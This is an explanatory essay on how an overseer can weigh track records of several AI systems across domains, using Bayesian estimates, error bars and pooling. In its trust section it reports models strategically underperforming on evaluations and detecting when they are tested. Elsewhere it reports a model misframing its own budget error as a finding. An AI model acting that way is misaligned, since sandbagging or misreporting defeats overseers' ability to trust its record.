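# How to allocate trust and oversight across several AI systems with uneven strengths

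## What has to be decided when several AI systems share the work?

Anyone who uses several AI systems has to decide how much to trust each one. The systems have different strengths, nobody has time to check everything they produce, and a person or team, here called the overseer, is still responsible for the result. For each task, the overseer has to decide which system to use, whether to check its output, and what to believe about the system afterwards. Statistics and reliability engineering help with these decisions, and so does psychology, where researchers have studied how people use and misuse advice from machines since the early 1980s.

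The overseer's knowledge fits in a table with a row for each kind of work and a column for each system. Each cell holds the system's track record on that kind of work, which is how many of its outputs have been checked and how many of those were right. A check can be anything that tests whether an output was right, such as a lawyer rereading a contract, a program running the code, or another AI system looking for mistakes.

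Most cells are close to empty, even for organisations whose business is testing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 data suppliers. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains, from chip design to law, an average of fewer than 19 per domain. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks from one organisation's real work. An ordinary firm will usually have less data than that, and whenever a developer releases a new version, the firm can't be sure how much of the old column still applies.

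### Reliability belongs to a system and a domain together

Ideally, the overseer would fill each cell with the system's reliability, which is the probability that it correctly completes a task drawn from a given domain. A domain is a class of tasks, such as contract review, across which the overseer assumes a system's error rate is roughly uniform. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, a system is good at reviewing leases but poor at reviewing merger agreements. Splitting contract review into two domains would make the assumption safer but leave fewer results in each.

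We can say whether a system is reliable only after someone specifies the domain and what counts as correct. A November 2026 test by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, shows how much both matter.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's own staff do and graded the output by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Someone at Epoch who chose between them by the index would have had an even chance of picking the weaker assistant for Epoch's work.

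It is easy to misread these percentages as reliabilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the October round with earlier models, explain that the score is the share of rubric items an output meets, and that only 100% would mean the task is fine to automate. An article that meets 65% of the items is an article that Epoch would send back. By that standard neither model passed a single task in November, so an overseer who wanted finished work would write a zero in both columns. An overseer who wanted a first draft to repair would have a clear favourite. A lower bar changes the entries again: two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data center. (The set of tasks is also small, so I would be wrong to lean on the exact size of the gap.)

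The October round also shows how narrow a domain can be. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. But when the model had to design a graphic, with many examples of Epoch's style to follow, it produced a graph too cluttered to communicate anything well. An overseer who averaged both tasks into one score for "making graphs" would underrate the model on basic charts and overrate it on design.

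The ranking of two systems can change with the task. On the SemiAnalysis benchmark, Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, but call Astra bad at software engineering. The previous versions showed a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

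Weak cells may also be getting harder to notice. Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, thinks important gaps remain but no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). In Epoch's October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text a model may generate) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who did not ask about the budget could easily have accepted the finding.

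### Handing over the task, checking it, and learning from it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the options of an AI agent with a task. It can do the task itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, pass it to another agent it has come to trust, or try one it has never worked with. A human overseer has much the same options, and the last three correspond to a full cell, a partly filled cell and an empty cell.

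Delegation is sometimes defined broadly, as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. For questions about checking, it is more useful to define delegation narrowly, as letting a system act or answer before anyone has seen its output, and to distinguish it from adoption, which is accepting an output after looking at it. An overseer who lets a system write to a supplier on its own is delegating, while one who reads the system's draft and then sends it is adopting. In both cases the overseer can consider the system's track record and the nature of the task, but only adoption lets them judge the letter too.

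How much checking a task needs depends partly on its verifiability and reversibility, two properties that Tomašev and colleagues single out. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to establish that the outcome is right, and reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. A mathematical proof that a computer can verify requires almost no trust in whoever wrote it. Open-ended research requires either a system that has earned a lot of trust or expensive human attention. Deleting a database calls for more caution than flagging an entry in it. Contract review is difficult on both counts because a thorough check can mean doing the review again, and a missed clause may not be noticed until the client has signed.

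After a check, the overseer adds the result to the table and decides how far to change their opinion. That should depend on how many results the cell already held and how good the check was. The overseer also has to decide whether the result should affect any other cell. Which system gets the work affects what the overseer can learn later. Unchecked work adds nothing to the table, and a system that gets no contracts can't add to its record on contracts, so a few unlucky early results can count against it for a long time.

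### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will get things right, whereas reliance is the behaviour of using what it produces. An overseer may trust a system and still read every contract because one mistake would be ruinous, or distrust it and use it anyway because a deadline is close. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, so neither the overseer's trust nor their reliance changes it.

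Researchers have often treated trust and reliance as the same thing. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Its history of the field includes two uses of "trust calibration" from 1994. Bauhs and Cooke used the term for the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability, while Lee and Moray used it for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. In Bauhs and Cooke's experiment, information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. An overseer who corrects a team's beliefs about its AI systems may therefore not change how the team uses them.

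People over-rely on a system when they follow it even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it even though it is right. Older research on automation uses the related terms misuse and disuse, and Mehrotra and colleagues describe examples of both. Early users of computer-based decision aids accepted clearly incorrect advice. Operators in other settings ignored control systems they should have heeded, which contributed to accidents.

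An overseer can over-rely on a system in a single case, by accepting a wrong output, without having trusted it too much overall. Suppose a system gets nine tasks in ten right. An overseer who accepts everything will over-rely once in ten tasks, and one who rejects everything will under-rely nine times in ten. No policy avoids both errors unless the overseer can tell which output is wrong. Accepting everything may be the best choice if the one mistake has minor consequences, but if the consequences are severe, the overseer might do better to reject everything and do the work by hand.

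Trustworthiness can also cover more than reliability. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom the same review quotes, includes goodwill alongside competence. Whether or not an AI system can have goodwill, it may behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking, and its track record would then be a poor guide to the work that nobody checks. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier language models strategically underperformed on evaluations, and others in which models detected that they were being evaluated.

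### Three systems and a contract

Suppose an overseer uses three AI systems, A, B and C, for contract review, code and translation. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the number of correct outputs out of the number the overseer has checked.

| Domain | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 5 of 5 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 3 |
| Code | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 26 of 30 |
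| Translation | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 25 of 30 |

A new contract comes in. Which system should review it?

Five checks are too few to show that A is the best choice for contracts, even though it has made no mistakes and has the highest percentage in the top row. Its record could owe a lot to luck. B has been right 90% of the time over 20 checks.

Suppose instead that the overseer keeps a single score for each system, as people tend to do when they call one AI "better" than another. Adding up the columns gives A 26 of 35 (74%), B 41 of 50 (82%) and C 52 of 63 (83%). The overseer would then assign the contract to C, by a narrow margin, even though C got two of its three contracts wrong. Averaging each system's three percentages, with equal weight for each domain, reverses the order: A gets 83%, B 80% and C 68%. The totals favour C because 60 of its 63 checks were on code and translation, where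 it does well. Those checks reflect where the overseer happened to look, which may not match the task mix, meaning the share of each kind of task in the systems' actual work. Even the task mix is irrelevant here, because the task at hand is a contract.

Anyone who wants to give the contract to A has to explain why five results are enough, and whether A's 12 of 20 on code should count against it. Choosing B means explaining why its record, with two mistakes, should beat A's perfect one. There is also a case for C, which was right on 51 of 60 tasks in the other two domains. Its poor record on contracts rests on three checks, one of which might have come out differently with another lawyer.

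## How much does a short track record show?

System A has passed all five of its checks on contracts, and system B has passed 18 of 20, or 90%. To compare them, the overseer needs a method that accounts for the number of checks as well as the percentage passed. The usual choice is the Beta-binomial model. The overseer starts with a belief about a system's reliability and updates it after every check, and the model gives a best estimate of that reliability and a range of plausible values.

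### From a prior belief to an estimate

A system's reliability in one domain, r, is its chance of success on a task there. The overseer doesn't know r, so they begin with a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each value between 0 and 1. If the tasks are independent and r is the same for each, the probability of s successes and f failures in a given order is rˢ(1 − r)ᶠ. To apply Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies the prior at each value of r by this probability, then rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.

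A Beta distribution makes the multiplication easy. Beta(a, b) is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹, so multiplying it by rˢ(1 − r)ᶠ only adds the exponents, and the result is Beta(a + s, b + f). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). After the checks the mean is therefore

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f),

which is also the probability that the system gets the next task right.

In effect, a and b are counts of imagined past successes and failures, and their sum is the prior strength. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every reliability as equally plausible and has a strength of two results. With it, A's five successes give Beta(6, 1), with a mean of 6/7, or 0.857. B's 18 successes and two failures give Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 19/22, or 0.864. B's mean is higher by only 1/154, so if both means were exactly right, B would get about one more contract right than A in every 154.

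The 95% credible interval is the range that contains the reliability with 95% probability, given the prior and the checks. We can find A's interval by hand, because under Beta(6, 1) the probability that r lies below x is x⁶. Setting x⁶ to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives an interval from 54% to 99.6%, so A might be nearly flawless or might get almost half of all contracts wrong. B's interval, calculated by computer, runs from 70% to 97%.

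### The likelier winner can have the lower average

Which of the two is probably the better system? Suppose for a moment that B's reliability is exactly r. The chance that A's is higher is then 1 − r⁶. Since r is uncertain, the overseer has to average r⁶ over B's distribution, Beta(19, 3). Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

(19 × 20 × 21) / (25 × 26 × 27) = 7,980 / 17,550 = 0.455.

The probability that A is better is 1 − 0.455, or about 0.55. *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) gives a general formula for any two records. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use a simpler method. They draw a few thousand random values from each distribution and count how often the value from one is higher than the value from the other.

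So A is slightly more likely to be the better system even though B has the higher mean, because A's distribution is lopsided. A has a 26% chance of a reliability above 95%, against 8% for B, but it also has a 12% chance of a reliability below 70%, against 3% for B. When A is worse, the gap tends to be larger than when it is better. For someone who just wants the next contract done correctly, the mean is the right guide, and it is practically the same for both systems. The chance of being better matters more to someone deciding which system to test further.

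A few checks can sometimes settle a comparison. C got one of three contracts right, which gives a Beta(2, 3) distribution with a mean of 40%, and the chance that C is better than B is under 2%. But if another lawyer had passed one of C's two failures, that chance would be 11%, so one mistaken check can change the result a lot in a record this short.

Whether A or B ranks higher also depends on the prior. Beta(½, ½), a common alternative to the uniform prior, has the weight of only one imagined result, and under it A leads by 92% to 88%. An overseer who expects contract reviewers to be right about 80% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of ten results, would start from Beta(8, 2), and A and B would tie at exactly 13/15, or about 87%. If the same expectation had the weight of 20 results, B would lead by 85% to 84%.

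Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior throughout because they want the results alone to determine the error bars, and they warn that a more opinionated prior can be arbitrary. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which develops a similar Bayesian method for language models, allows a prior built from earlier evidence about the model. A third approach is to avoid choosing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, carry a whole set of priors through the calculation and report the range of answers. Across the four priors used here, A's mean moves between 84% and 92%, while B's stays between 85% and 88%. That seems to me a fair picture of what 15 extra checks buy. (An overseer might also base the prior on the system's record in other domains, if those domains are related closely enough.)

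### What a spotless record rules out

A system with no recorded errors still has some error rate, and the overseer can calculate an upper limit for it. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

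With ten clean checks, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 26%, a little below the 30% that the shortcut gives. With A's five, it is 45%. A would need 29 contracts in a row without a mistake to bring the limit below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to safety testing, where failures are much rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. Even a clean result on 2,100 prompts, the largest test the paper reviews, is consistent with a failure rate of about one in 700. If a model's true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will find no failures 73% of the time.

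The limit is the highest error rate that the checks can't exclude, not an estimate of the actual rate. Drug regulators use the 3/n rule for side effects that no trial participant has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make these effects seem more common than they are. Likewise, five checks can't exclude an error rate of 45% for A, but that doesn't mean A is probably wrong on nearly half of its contracts.

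### Why the usual error bars fail on small samples

Evaluations of language models have often lacked error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) objected to highlighting the highest score without testing whether the lead was more than noise. In his example, one of two fictional models wins two benchmarks out of three, but once he accounts for uncertainty, only the other model's single win is statistically significant.

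Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For a success rate p over n tasks, the 95% error bar is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula works well on thousands of questions but gives nonsensical results on the contract records, as the last column shows.

| System | Contracts right | 95% credible interval (uniform prior) | 95% Wilson interval | 95% normal approximation |
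|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 54% to 99.6% | 57% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| B | 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% | 77% to 103% |
| C | 1 of 3 | 7% to 81% | 6% to 79% | −20% to 87% |

The formula estimates the spread from the observed percentage. For a perfect record that estimate is zero, so the bar shrinks to nothing, as if A were certain never to fail. The bell curve is also symmetrical and extends without limit in both directions, so B's bar runs past 100%. The Wilson interval (1927) doesn't shrink to nothing because it calculates the spread separately for each candidate reliability.

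Impossible values like these are easy to spot. Bowyer and colleagues looked for less visible errors by simulating 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true reliability. Error bars from the normal approximation were too narrow on small samples, and even with 100 questions the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Credible intervals and Wilson intervals both did well. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for large benchmarks but point out that specialised ones are expensive and therefore small. One contract dataset they cite cost an estimated $2 million and has 510 documents across 25 types of contract, or about 20 per type.

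*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports Wilson intervals because many of its results are exactly 0% or 100%. Each experimental condition has 25 trials, five more than B's contract record, and the paper treats 25 as too few to interpret a condition on its own.

None of these simple intervals is reliable if the checks aren't independent. If A's five contracts all came from the same template, they might count as closer to one result than to five. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that his correction is also inadequate for small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width.

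### How many checks it takes to tell two systems apart

Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 80%. That gap would matter to most law firms, since the second system makes twice as many mistakes. How many contracts would the overseer have to check to notice it?

The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning that two equally good systems would trigger a false alarm one time in 20, and 80% power, meaning that the overseer would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve. Miller's formula then gives

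(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

checks for each system, or nearly 400 in total. The SemiAnalysis benchmark, with its average of fewer than 19 tasks per domain, is nowhere near that. With about 22 checks per system, the overseer could distinguish 90% only from something as poor as 55%.

Giving both systems the same contracts reduces the number of checks needed, provided they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose their results have a correlation of 0.5. In 100 contracts, both systems would then fail on about eight, only the weaker one on 12, and only the stronger one on two. The 86 contracts on which their results match don't favour either system, so the comparison depends on the 12 to 2 split in the rest. If the results were unrelated, the split would be 18 to 8, which luck could more easily produce. With the correlation, the formula gives about 102 shared contracts,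 or just over 200 checks instead of nearly 400.

That is still far more than most overseers can manage. A Bayesian method can work with less if it uses information about the tasks. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to six well-known models ten times each to learn how often each model answered each question correctly. They then gave the questions to a new model and calculated where it probably belonged in the ranking. The method still found the right place with 20 questions, but with ten or fewer, no place had a probability above 50%.

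I would not take 20 as a general figure. The researchers picked questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and they only had to sort each new model into one of seven broad bands. Twenty contracts that happen to arrive in a given month won't be as informative. But the overseer could borrow the idea by keeping a few contracts that some systems get right and others get wrong, and testing each new system on those.

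### When to stop checking

So far the number of checks has been fixed in advance, but an overseer can also look at the results as they come in and stop once they know enough. This makes a conventional significance test unreliable, because someone who keeps testing until the difference between two systems looks significant will eventually find one by chance. The Beta-binomial estimate avoids this problem because it depends only on the prior and the results, not on why the overseer stopped.

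Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, turned this into a tool called optstop at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The tool recalculates the credible interval as results arrive and ends the test when the interval is narrower than a width the user has set. It also ends the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, because reaching the set width could take too long. Both rules apply to repeated attempts at a single task and to a model's overall score on a group of tasks.

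Pilditch tested the tool on nine evaluations, each with about 2,000 planned trials. He let every evaluation run to the end and recorded where the tool would have stopped. With a target width of five percentage points, stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The early and final scores differed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. For tasks marked right or wrong, as contracts are in the example, stopping early would have saved 59% to 84% of the trials.

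Even so, those right-or-wrong tests used roughly 300 to 800 trials each. A system that is 90% reliable needs about 550 independent checks before its 95% interval is five points wide. An overseer who accepts an interval 20 points wide needs only 35 to 40, so most of the saving available to a small firm comes from accepting a less precise estimate. Pilditch also warns that the savings will be smaller in leaner tests and that the tasks should come in random order. In a simulation, the model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

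By default, optstop requires an interval five times narrower when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because safety testers don't want to miss a rare success at something dangerous. It has no such requirement near 100%. An overseer about to let a system send contracts out unread needs to catch rare failures instead, so they should record failures as the outcome of interest. The narrower interval will then apply when failures are rare.

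Choosing which task to check next can also reduce the number of checks needed. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep a separate Beta distribution for each task and next run the task that should reduce overall uncertainty most. On two tests of AI agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than treating all tasks alike. It hardly helped on a set of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them, leaving little uncertainty to reduce.

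### The best-looking record is probably flattered by luck

A's record stood out because it was the best in its row, which is a reason to doubt it. Suppose three systems are each 80% reliable and the overseer checks five contracts from each. The chance that at least one system gets all five right is 70%. The best of the three records will average 94%, which is 14 percentage points too high. With 100 checks each, the best record would still average about three points too high.

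The top score in a ranking tends to overstate the winner's ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on 14 public AI benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each subset, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the subset than on the full set. After scaling for the number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

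On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point change is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues could not confidently separate the top 13 of the 173 models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reports a similar result for another public ranking, where a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

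A sensible prior removes some of the overestimate. With a uniform prior, the estimate for a record of five out of five drops from 100% to 86%, and with a prior centred on 80% and given the weight of 20 results, it drops to 84%. If the prior matches how reliable such systems generally are, the estimate needs no further correction for the overseer having picked the system with the best record, but in practice nobody knows that prior exactly.

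The alternative is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and score it on another. When Xu and colleagues did this with the two halves of each benchmark, the leader's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.4 points on average, and their correction reduced the difference to 0.7. An overseer who noticed A because of its five correct contracts could set those aside and judge it only on new ones. That would discard A's entire record, so the overseer may prefer to keep the five results and start from a more sceptical prior.

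## When do results in one domain count as evidence about another?

System C has passed only one of its three contract checks, but it has passed 51 of 60 on code and translation. The code and translation results should improve the overseer's opinion of its contract work if systems that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others. The overseer then needs to know how strong that tendency is.

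Statisticians call giving each system a single score, as in the totals that put C at 83%, complete pooling. C's two failed contracts then hardly affect its score. With no pooling, the overseer judges each cell only by its own checks, so C gets 33% on contracts from three results. *AI Cartography* (2026), which maps how AI benchmarks relate to one another, says that many leaderboards treat every benchmark as a measure of a separate, unrelated ability, and calls this assumption naive.

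Partial pooling estimates each domain from its own results and, to a degree that depends on the data, from results in related domains. The idea goes back to Laplace and Gauss, according to *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020).

### How far the other domains should pull the estimate

The Beta-binomial estimate already has a place for results from other domains, because they can supply the prior. C's 51 of 60 gives a prior mean of 0.85. The overseer also has to choose the prior strength, k. After s successes in n contract checks, the estimate is

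(s + 0.85k) / (n + k).

With a strength of 10, C's estimate on contracts is 9.5/13, or 0.73. With a strength of 2, it is 2.7/5, or 0.54.

Estimates based on short records move more than those based on long ones. At a strength of 10, C's estimate, based on three contracts, moves from 33% to 73%, while B's, based on 20, only moves from 90% to 86%. This is because, as *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) explains, the less certain a group's own estimate is, the more the model pulls it towards the overall estimate.

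The table applies the formula to all three systems. Each system's prior mean is its record in the other two domains, which is 70% for A, 77% for B and 85% for C.

| Prior strength | A on contracts | B on contracts | C on contracts | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 100% | 90% | 33% | A |
| 2 | 91% | 89% | 54% | A |
| 10 | 80% | 86% | 73% | B |
| 50 | 73% | 80% | 82% | C |

A leads at strengths below about 3, B from there to about 38, and C above that. So an overseer can justify giving the contract to any of the three, depending on how closely they think the domains are related. A loses the contract because of its 12 of 20 on code once the results from other domains are worth more than three or four contract checks.

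### Estimating how uneven a system is

The right prior strength depends on how much a system's reliability varies between domains. If its reliabilities have a mean of m and a standard deviation of d, the right strength is m(1 − m)/d² − 1. For a system that averages 85%, the strength is 50 if the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, about 10 if it is 11 points, and about 2 if it is 21 points.

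A hierarchical model estimates this spread from the records themselves. It can't use the differences between the observed percentages directly, because some of them are due to luck. C scored 87% on code and 83% on translation, with 30 checks each. Even if C were equally reliable at both, its two scores would differ by about 7 points on average through luck alone, so the observed gap isn't evidence of unevenness. The model therefore calculates how probable the records would be under many possible strengths and gives more weight to the strengths that fit better.

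With the mean fixed at 85%, a strength of 50 makes C's three records about 11 times as probable as a strength of 2 does, but only about twice as probable as a strength of 10 does. A's records run from 60% to 100%, yet they fit all three strengths about equally well. The overseer can be fairly sure that 2 is too low for C but can't tell whether 10 or 50 is closer, and the choice between B and C for the contract depends on which it is. Three domains are too few to measure a spread, so the overseer also needs to know how uneven AI systems usually are.

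With more data, hierarchical models do well. The US standards agency NIST found that a related kind of model gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, provided its assumptions fitted the data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on a benchmark of agent tasks. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resamples whole groups of results.

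### HiBayES and HIP-LLM

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical statistical model, which groups questions within subdomains, subdomains within domains, and domains within AI models. The estimates at each level cluster around the estimate for the level above, so a low score on one reasoning test also lowers the estimate for another.

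In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its reliability at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain estimates.

The example also shows why an overseer should check someone else's prior before copying it. Under its prior, the reliability of a system that is 85% reliable would differ between domains by only about one percentage point, which corresponds to a prior strength in the hundreds. Luettgau and colleagues had thousands of answers that could correct this assumption, but an overseer using the same prior with three contracts would conclude that C is almost as good at contracts as at code.

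HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, shares less information. It estimates a common mean and prior strength for subdomains of the same domain, such as Python and C++ within coding, but treats separate domains as independent. The paper argues that coding and law, for example, rely on different competences, so failures in one provide little information about the other. On that view, system C's record on code is no evidence about its work on contracts. An overseer who disagrees can make code and contracts subdomains of one larger domain.

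The set of priors in HIP-LLM can come from vague expectations. An assessor might expect a system to be right 80% to 90% of the time and give that expectation as much weight as 30 to 100 past results. HIP-LLM then tries different combinations of values within those ranges.

HIP-LLM calculates an overall figure by weighting each subdomain by its share of the task mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how much the weights matter using two reading tests, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (high-school comprehension questions). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, while GPT-4o scored 91% and 55%. If RACE-H questions rise from 10% to 90% of the work, Sonnet's weighted score falls from 89% to 85%, but GPT-4o's falls from 87% to 59%. GPT-4o's 55% is doubtful, because another passage in the same paper ranks it second of four models on RACE-H.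 The arithmetic still shows that a wrong estimate of the task mix matters most for uneven systems.

They also compared the methods on simulated data with a true overall reliability of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 results in each of four subdomains. With the correct task mix, separate estimates without pooling were off by 0.8 percentage points and HiBayES by 1.1. HIP-LLM gave a range of answers that were off by between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Weighting subdomains by dataset size instead raised the error without pooling to 1.3 points. Pooling brought no clear benefit, but this test was unlikely to show one because every subdomain had at least 100 results and only the overall figure was scored. Pooling should help most with individual cells that are nearly empty.

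### Runs of tasks and the assumption of independence

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a system completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. This can change the choice of system. With a uniform prior and no pooling, A has a 38% chance of getting the next ten contracts all right, compared with 30% for B. The two were almost level for a single contract, but A might be nearly flawless, which matters more over many contracts. Pooling at a strength of 10 makes it less likely that A is nearly flawless, and B then leads by 26% to 18%.

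These calculations assume that each task succeeds or fails independently once we know the system's reliability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and exclude long agent runs. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how an agent in such a run can act on a shaky guess that becomes part of its history, then treat that guess as fact in the next step. An agent that misreads a definition in the first of 20 related contracts may repeat the mistake in the other 19, so the results are no more independent than those from contracts that share a template. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that there may be no record of which steps were right, so the overseer can't always tell where the errors began.

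Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested a mild form of dependence. They put 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session, then recalculated their estimates as if the growing conversation history had raised the model's success rate from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. The estimates shifted smoothly, which is reassuring about small changes in the average success rate, but the test didn't cover failures that come in clusters.

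Repeating a task doesn't provide independent evidence about a domain. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, Luettgau and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that models usually passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. When results are that consistent, ten attempts at each of three contracts provide little more evidence than one attempt at each, so the overseer learns more from new contracts.

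### Do AI abilities go together?

Researchers have tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models in six creative domains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73.

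The subject of a question may matter little. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Subject labels such as mathematics or engineering explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. With so few models, the study could have missed weaker differences between subjects.

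There are exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, yet a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. (A correlation in that study can rest on as few as five models.)

On the whole, these results count against treating coding and law as completely independent, but they don't show that a system is equally reliable at both. A correlation between two tests means that models that do better than others on one tend to do better on the other, even if every model scores much lower on one of them. The four models in the HIP-LLM study all scored between 44% and 47% on one coding test and between 88% and 91% on BoolQ. Using a model's BoolQ score to estimate its coding score would give an error of more than 40 points, compared with at most three points using another model's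 coding score.

An overseer should therefore consider how the other systems did on contracts as well as how C did in other domains. A and B together passed 23 of 25 contracts, or 92%, so the contracts seem to have been easy. C did better than A and B combined on both code (87% to 70%) and translation (83% to 80%). Given both facts, the prior mean for C on contracts should be at least 92%, not 85%. With a mean of 92% and a strength of 10, the estimate after C's three checks is 78%. That is higher than before, but the higher prior also makes C's two failures more surprising, and a weakness in contracts would explain them.

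The published correlations probably overstate how well an overseer can predict results in one domain from results in another, because they come from samples that include both weak and strong models. An overseer choosing among the best systems is comparing models with a much narrower range of ability. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.73 across all models, and the candidates vary only a quarter as much as the full sample on the first test. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the candidates is about 0.26. That would fit Epoch's experience with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied on Epoch's general index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

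### What unevenness does to an average

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it has mastered, and the longer the span between two pylons, the less safe it is to cross. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience, weighted by distance, is 6.8 metres. A person who considers anything under 6 metres safe would accept the bridge based on the first average but not the second.

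How well a system performs overall depends on the mix of tasks it is given. A test with the same number of questions on every topic will overstate how well a system will perform if its weak topics make up most of the work.

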